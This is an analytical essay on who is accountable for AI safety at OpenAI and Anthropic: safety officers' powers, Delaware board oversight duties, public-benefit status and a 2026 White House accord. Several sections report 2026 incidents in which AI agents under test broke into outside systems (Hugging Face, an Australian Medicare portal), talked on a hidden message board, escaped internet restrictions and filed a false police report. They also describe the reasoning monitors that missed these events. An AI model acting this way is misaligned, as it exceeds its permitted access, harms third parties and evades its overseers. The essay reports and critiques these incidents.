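Naming a person as responsible for safety can do harm if that person has too little power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice at handling such situations.

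Elish was writing about front-line workers, so her idea applies only by extension to a head of preparedness, who has an office and a staff. It still describes a plausible failure. For example, the head of preparedness at an AI company might ask for a month to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, and the chief executive might allow only a week because a rival is about to release something similar. If criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital network, reporters and legislators will ask what the head of preparedness was doing, because the title implies responsibility for preparing the company. The company can then replace that person without changing the schedule that caused the failure.

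Whether an officer is in a crumple zone therefore depends on what they could have stopped. On paper, Kaplan could have stopped a release, so it would usually be fair to ask him why he didn't. Scandinaro could have recommended against one, so it would be fair to ask whether his tests were sound and his warnings clear, but the decision to go ahead would be Altman's.

Anthropic's rule also requires its chief executive, Amodei, to approve each risk report himself, which makes it harder for him to say that he left the matter to Kaplan, his safety officer.

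### Two security chiefs

No AI safety officer has faced a court case like this, but two American heads of computer security have. Both jobs are senior and technical, and both are publicly associated with preventing a harm that the person in the job cannot prevent alone.

In November 2016, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, learned that hackers had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days before, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals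 court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

Evidence at the trial showed that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had known about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement in which it admitted the concealment and helped with the case against Sullivan. The outcome is close to Braithwaite's warning about companies that offer up an individual to take the blame, except that Sullivan was neither junior nor innocent.

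Timothy Brown was in charge of security at SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had secretly altered its updates to get into its customers' systems, an attack US officials attributed to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, but not the chief executive. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the claims but allowed one to continue, about a statement on the company's website that allegedly overstated its security. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years, and he paid no penalty.

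Neither man fits Elish's description neatly. Sullivan was convicted for concealing the breach, an act he had plenty of control over. Brown had little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service by himself, but the claim against him that survived longest concerned a description of the company's defences that he was well placed to correct. The authorities pursued both men over their honesty, not over whether they had done enough to prevent the harm.

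Under the laws described here, an AI safety officer might be personally liable for a false statement about a model's safeguards, but will not be liable for approving a model that causes a disaster. The risk will grow at Anthropic once investors can buy its shares, because they may rely on the risk reports that Kaplan approves, and the SEC could treat a misleading report much as it treated the SolarWinds website.

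In the Brown case, the SEC built part of its complaint on Brown's own internal warnings that the company's systems were vulnerable. Lawyers might therefore advise other security chiefs to write fewer such warnings. Anthropic's policy counters that incentive by requiring the company to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. If an officer toned down a report, colleagues who know the models and have a channel for complaints would see it.

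### Anthropic and OpenAI against the five conditions

Anthropic's arrangement comes closest of those in the table to binding a person. OpenAI's head of preparedness is the weaker of the two named posts. The councils and unnamed risk owners at the other three companies would not meet the first condition, at least as their 2025 frameworks described them.

| Condition | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's head of preparedness |
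|---|---|---|
| Named person | Kaplan, though the policy names only the post | Scandinaro, but without the final decision |
| Defined duty | Partly: he must approve each risk report, but "relevant" decisions and "sufficient" resources are open to interpretation | Broad: to lead the strategy and execution of the framework |
| Date | A risk report every three to six months | Tests before major releases, with no fixed date |
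| Outside check | A yearly review of procedure; review of substance in some cases | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Consequence for failure | None stated | None stated |

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of the decisions themselves only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A highly capable model is one that could roughly replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Amodei says that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work there.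 These checks are better than any Price faced, but they examine the company and its reports more than they examine Kaplan.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the outsiders it pays for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was clear enough for an outsider to understand what success meant, but the company compared the results itself and did not specify in the published goal who would have had to explain a failure.

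When nobody has to account for missing a safety deadline, a company can move the deadline, as Anthropic did. In its 2024 review of its first policy, the company disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the three-month testing interval with a six-month one so that staff would not have to rush. The delay hardly mattered, the reason for the longer interval was fair, and few companies would have admitted being late.

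The easiest repair would be to separate Kaplan's posts, or to require the trust's consent before anyone removes the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone with less to gain from a release could then hold the job and keep it after using the veto. It is harder to design a consequence for someone as rich as Kaplan is about to become. A fine on the scale of Abarca's would mean nothing to him. Losing the post might matter to him, and so might a rule that he could not sell some of his shares until an outside reviewer had confirmed that he did what the policy requires of him. Kaplan and Amodei are unlikely to propose either, so the board and the trust would probably have to.

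## What must the boards of AI developers oversee, and who can enforce it?

Anthropic's directors could separate Kaplan's two posts, and OpenAI's could give the head of preparedness a veto. Whether the law requires such steps depends largely on Delaware, where both companies are incorporated. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors and officers to set up systems for reporting serious risks to them and to pay attention to the reports. Unlike the culpability algorithms, this duty applies directly to the board. But directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, and they breach it only if they act in bad faith. People harmed by an AI system generally cannot enforce it.

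### From referral payments to aircraft

Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company cases without a jury, approved a settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty:

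- The directors utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or control.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of risks that need their attention.

If Price's hospital group were a Delaware company, its directors might commit the first breach by never setting up a way for safety warnings to reach them. They might commit the second by knowingly ignoring the pharmacist's letter after it reached them. A board that discussed the letter and then renewed the contract would probably have committed neither breach, even if renewing was a poor decision.

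*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a court later ruled that boards must oversee mission-critical risks "more rigorously".

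Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue the directors for both kinds of breach. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that senior executives also owe a duty of oversight. The company's former head of human resources had to watch for serious problems in his own area and report them upwards. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. The court later dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem, and left the board to decide whether the company should sue the former head of human resources.

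### Why bad faith is hard to prove

To prove bad faith, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most large Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for it. In an October 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee lists breach of the duty of oversight as one of four forms of corporate bad faith, alongside intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law and corporate waste.

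The law firm Akerman calls oversight claims "notoriously difficult to litigate". Shareholders must allege specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, so they usually begin by asking for the board's minutes. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes helped shareholders because they recorded no regular discussion of food safety. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal board documents.

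Even a mediocre reporting system is usually enough to defeat a claim. Gibson's committees and reporting lines did not protect him from liability in New Zealand, but in Delaware they would probably have ended the case. This leniency guards against hindsight, since almost any reporting system looks inadequate after a disaster. The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions in a similar way. But the leniency also lets directors avoid liability while doing much less than a conscientious board would.

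The Blue Bell and Boeing cases both settled without a verdict, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

### The risks that an AI board has to watch

Delaware's courts have given no clear test for which risks are mission-critical. The Safra Center suggests that these risks include breaking laws that govern the company's core business. Courts have been more reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary commercial risks.

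California's SB 53 therefore matters to boards even though it imposes no penalty on them. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains that developers' duties include internal governance practices and managing catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models that evade the company's oversight. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Directors who have no way to learn whether the company meets these duties would be neglecting a law written for the company's main product.

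Cyberattacks are also hard to dismiss as a side issue. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model at its "Critical" level for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Boards are much less likely to be required to oversee harms that break no law, such as the loss of translators' jobs, even if those harms affect more people.

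Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) goes further, arguing that directors are already exposed to liability under the duty of oversight if their companies deploy recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It draws this argument by analogy from earlier cases, and no Delaware court appears to have ruled on such a claim against an AI developer's board.

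Blue Bell and Boeing suggest the minimum that such a board would need: a committee responsible for safety, regular time on its agenda, a rule about what managers must report, and minutes that show what the directors asked. For an AI developer, the reports should at least cover:

- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, before internal use as well as before release;
- every case in which a model left its test environment or entered a system without permission, including those that did no damage;
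- every occasion on which safety staff asked for more time or stronger safeguards and managers refused.

Managers have the strongest reason to leave out the refusals, so the committee should sometimes meet safety staff without the chief executive.

AI developers also use models to watch other models, which complicates the directors' position. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Delaware protects good-faith reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. A court would examine whether the directors had made a sustained effort to understand the algorithm's role and whether anyone had validated and reviewed it, but would not judge the algorithm's quality. Matera (2026), a professor of corporate law, argues that AI monitoring makes good faith harder to demonstrate but leaves richer records, which could help either side.

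Suppose a monitoring system flags 10,000 suspicious actions a day and staff have time to read 50. If one of the unread flags was for a real attack, the log will be evidence that the company had a warning. It will count against the directors only if other records show that they knew how few flags anyone read. A director who never asked may therefore be safer in court than one who asked and did too little, which would discourage directors from asking even though the duty is meant to make boards better informed.

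### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons are therefore in a stronger position if shareholders complain.

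The status does much less to compel a delay. Directors owe no legal duty to the affected people merely because the company is supposed to consider them. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept how they balance the competing interests unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over that decision, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion, $2 million would be a millionth of the company. Many investment funds could meet that threshold, but few of the people a model might injure could.

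OpenAI's charter is stricter on this point. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, directors of the operating company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

### OpenAI's safety committee

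OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which still controls the operating company by appointing and removing its directors. OpenAI had proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and in October 2025 agreed not to oppose a revised version, on conditions that protect the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the operating company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information regularly given to its directors. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford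 law professor Robert Bartlett said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

On paper, this gives Kolter's committee more power than the head of preparedness has, and a way to overrule Altman. But the agreement doesn't specify any case in which the committee must act. It requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the operating company's board, so most of the others can supervise a company they also help run. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the operating company's own compliance chief helps provide it. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

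Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One partial counterexample is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who dismissed him then lost their seats.

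There is no public record of the safety committee halting a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports her explanation but does not mention the committee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it or was only told about it. OpenAI could publish the committee's decisions, with security details removed, without revealing its members' discussions.

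### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's main power is to elect most of Anthropic's directors. The company's safety policy also gives it rights over risk reports and outside reviewers, but it has no general right to halt a model. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they would usually have to persuade the board or replace directors, and the model could be released before they succeeded.

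The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, according to the company's announcements. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or forcing the company to delay a model.

As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company and shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust's terms, but members of the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, could not. Because Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, the attorneys general do not have the power over it that they used in negotiating with OpenAI.

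### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

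It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

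The fourth layer is close to what the Delaware courts found missing at Blue Bell and Boeing. The third layer is less strict than it sounds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

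The companies agreed to deadlines for the accord two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have had a board committee meet to review compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing either deadline, and a company could meet both with an auditor who has barely started work and a committee that has met once.

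The accord may still have a legal effect that its signatories did not intend. If an auditor tells a board committee in writing that the controls are failing and the committee does nothing, shareholders have much of the evidence they need to prove the second kind of breach. Directors therefore have a reason to act on critical reports, but also a reason to choose an auditor who writes mild reports. A common standard for audits would make that harder.

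### Who can go to court

| Duty | Whom it is meant to serve | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of oversight | The company and its shareholders | The company, or shareholders on its behalf |
| Balancing duty of a public benefit corporation | Shareholders, affected people and the stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The public | California's attorney general |
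| Anthropic's trust, as of 2023 | The public, through the company's mission | The company and some long-standing shareholders |
| White House accord | The public | Nobody |

Shareholders who sue over oversight do so on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. When outsiders suffer most of the harm, shareholders may have little reason to sue. If a model damages a hospital's computers but the developer loses neither customers nor money, for example, there is little for them to recover. The duty also depends on where a company is incorporated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3 per cent for shareholders bringing such a suit.

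Attorneys general can enforce a board's duties without owning shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take disputes over his agreement with OpenAI to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Members of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit must be available to meet his office twice a year.

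In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition. Both rest on ordinary laws that a state could also use against a developer with no nonprofit parent. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab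 had identified.

The complaint concerns the company's conduct. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth before safety and OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court could order OpenAI to change its testing without establishing who made that choice.

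### What injured people can ask for

A person or company harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the developer for negligence. Because that claim rests on the developer's duty to them, they cannot use it to enforce the directors' duty to the developer. They have no right to see the board's minutes before suing, and no say in a settlement between the directors and the shareholders.

Boeing's settlement illustrates the difficulty for a restorative account. Besides the money, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience of aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. These were sensible steps to prevent another crash, and they came from a case about the directors' own conduct. But the shareholders' lawyers negotiated them, the money went to Boeing, and the passengers' families were not parties. The case dealt with whose obligation it was to act,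 but not with what the families needed.

An attorney general could do somewhat better. California's agreement requires OpenAI to work with Bonta's office on the agenda for their meetings, and it does not prevent him from asking to bring people whom the company's models have harmed. He could also ask for Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, to attend. The agreement entitles him to meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee and senior people from the operating company, but not with Kolter. OpenAI could refuse both requests without breaking the agreement.

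## Who answered for the AI incidents of 2026, and did their promises hold?

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney in October 2026 to face people affected by its models, and he apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. He probably came closer than any other leader to answering in person for the three incidents described here. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what their models had done and kept some of the promises they made afterwards. They have said much less about who chose the safeguards and who decided when to tell the victims.

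- In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- Between April and July, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests.
- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

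### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

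This is a local rationality defence, and may be a good one, because those leaders could not weigh a warning that never reached them. But someone was responsible for how the company passed on warnings, much as NASA's leaders were before the Challenger launch. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those practices.

The choice of safeguards is easier to judge. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether someone decided to leave the tests unmonitored or nobody considered monitoring them.

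Its account also does not discuss whether a release deadline played any part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is one former employee's opinion, but a review that leaves out deadlines is not enough to rebut it.

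OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a separate report on the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The reviewers did not review OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company learned of the agents' behaviour. Their report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little evidence about the people in charge of them.

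Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Its August account describes the notice it gave Hugging Face but mentions no compensation.

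### A blameless review at Anthropic

Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began checking 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic was working with them to repair the damage and was still trying to reach the third.

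Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside partner that provided the test environment. It listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. It also wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture".

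Software engineers use the term "blameless postmortem" for a review that looks for causes without assigning individual fault. This is fair to an engineer who misunderstood a setting. It works less well for a decision to test models with dangerous skills without anyone watching in real time, because that decision concerns staff, money and priorities. Anthropic was generous to its partner and candid about its own mistakes, but it took responsibility as a company, so no individual had to explain a decision.

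Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity tests. In October, the company disclosed that one of its models had in July sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Infobae adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed reporting some incidents.

### Kwon in Sydney

OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon instead.

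Kwon told the hearing on 6 October, "I want to begin with an apology." He said OpenAI's response had not been good enough and the company should have told the affected parties much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

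When the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, Kwon replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. His answer at least explains the choice not to tell ministers, but the press accounts of his testimony do not identify these people or make clear whether Kwon was one of them. They would also need to attend a restorative meeting.

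Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since other people may use agents to attack them deliberately, but it was awkward to offer alongside an apology to an organisation that OpenAI's agent had just breached.

OpenAI said that its agent had not opened any personal health records. It apologised to Australia, promised faster notice, and offered a review of its agents' testing back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a taskforce and was considering whether the breach had broken the law.

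### Three dismissals

None of these accounts mentions disciplinary action over the incidents. A just culture would protect an employee who saw something unfamiliar in May and did not recognise the danger, so the lack of punishment is not in itself a failure. But it is harder to defend when nobody has published a review of the choices more senior people made.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up or talk to outsiders.

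The published evidence does not show who is right. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, an outside check will find less if staff share Balesni's fear, because AI researchers can stop sending messages as easily as the New Zealand pilots disabled their cockpit recorders.

### Pauses and faster warnings

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. On 26 August, it said that run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It restarted the run two days later, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI may have gathered enough evidence by then, but it had not published a test that outsiders could use to check whether it had.

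It also tightened its rules for stopping dangerous activity. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they train or take tests with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI set no date and named no outsider who had to approve the restart, and it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

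Anthropic also paused some work. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, refers to a temporary halt in AI training. The company's own August post described narrower measures: a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

Kwon's promise of faster notice had a modest early success. He told the committee that new alarms had helped OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That was far quicker than in the Medicare case, but the fact that there was another hack suggests that OpenAI was still struggling to contain its agents.

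### Evaluators with a desk

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access.

METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly strong. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove material only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. The team cannot see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, details of the models' design.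 Not seeing the exchanges with lawyers could matter after an accident, when executives may discuss their own decisions mainly with lawyers.

Anthropic's other choices are easier to criticise. It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*), evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

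OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the deals fall short of Altman's pledge to give them employee-level access. OpenAI instead bases each assessor's access on what a particular evaluation needs. The company presented the deals as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention his pledge.

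One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. That helps, but the rule could still keep out employees' accounts, which are often the best evidence of why a manager dismissed a warning.

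Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on the companies' decisions. Neither company has promised to delay a model if an embedded evaluator objects.

| Promise | Conditions for binding that it meets | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: hold its largest training run until it has more evidence of safety | None clearly | Restarted on 28 August |
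| OpenAI, August: pause after a severe alert unless staff show within 30 minutes that it is false | Defined duty and time limit | Another agent got past its restrictions in September; OpenAI stopped the run |
| OpenAI, October: notify affected parties immediately | Defined duty and time limit | New South Wales heard within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing |
| Anthropic, September: admit evaluators with employee-like access | Named person (Amodei), defined duty, outside check | METR's access began by 15 October |
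| OpenAI, September: match Anthropic's pledge | Named person (Altman), defined duty, partial outside check | Four narrower agreements on 16 November |

None of the five promises specifies a consequence for failure. Anthropic's evaluator pledge held best, partly because METR can tell the public if the company withholds too much.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

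The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence. Kaplan defended the change on similar grounds. A hospital executive could make the same argument for buying the cheap vials when every rival buys them. The same revision also introduced the company's risk reports and safety roadmap.

The history of the pause pledge supports the objection by Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, that nothing in the policy is a commitment. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, so it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it for that reason.

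The five conditions do not fully solve this problem, because Anthropic removed its duty to pause before anyone had established that the duty applied. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to need someone else's consent to weaken the promise, as OpenAI needs California's consent to end their agreement.

Anthropic still paused some of its work in the summer, although its policy no longer contained the old pledge. Dropping the pledge did make it harder for outsiders to argue that Anthropic had to pause. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies cited their recent voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules on advanced AI (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). If competition makes a pause too costly for one company to promise, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every company.

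### The Federal Trade Commission and the Senate

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

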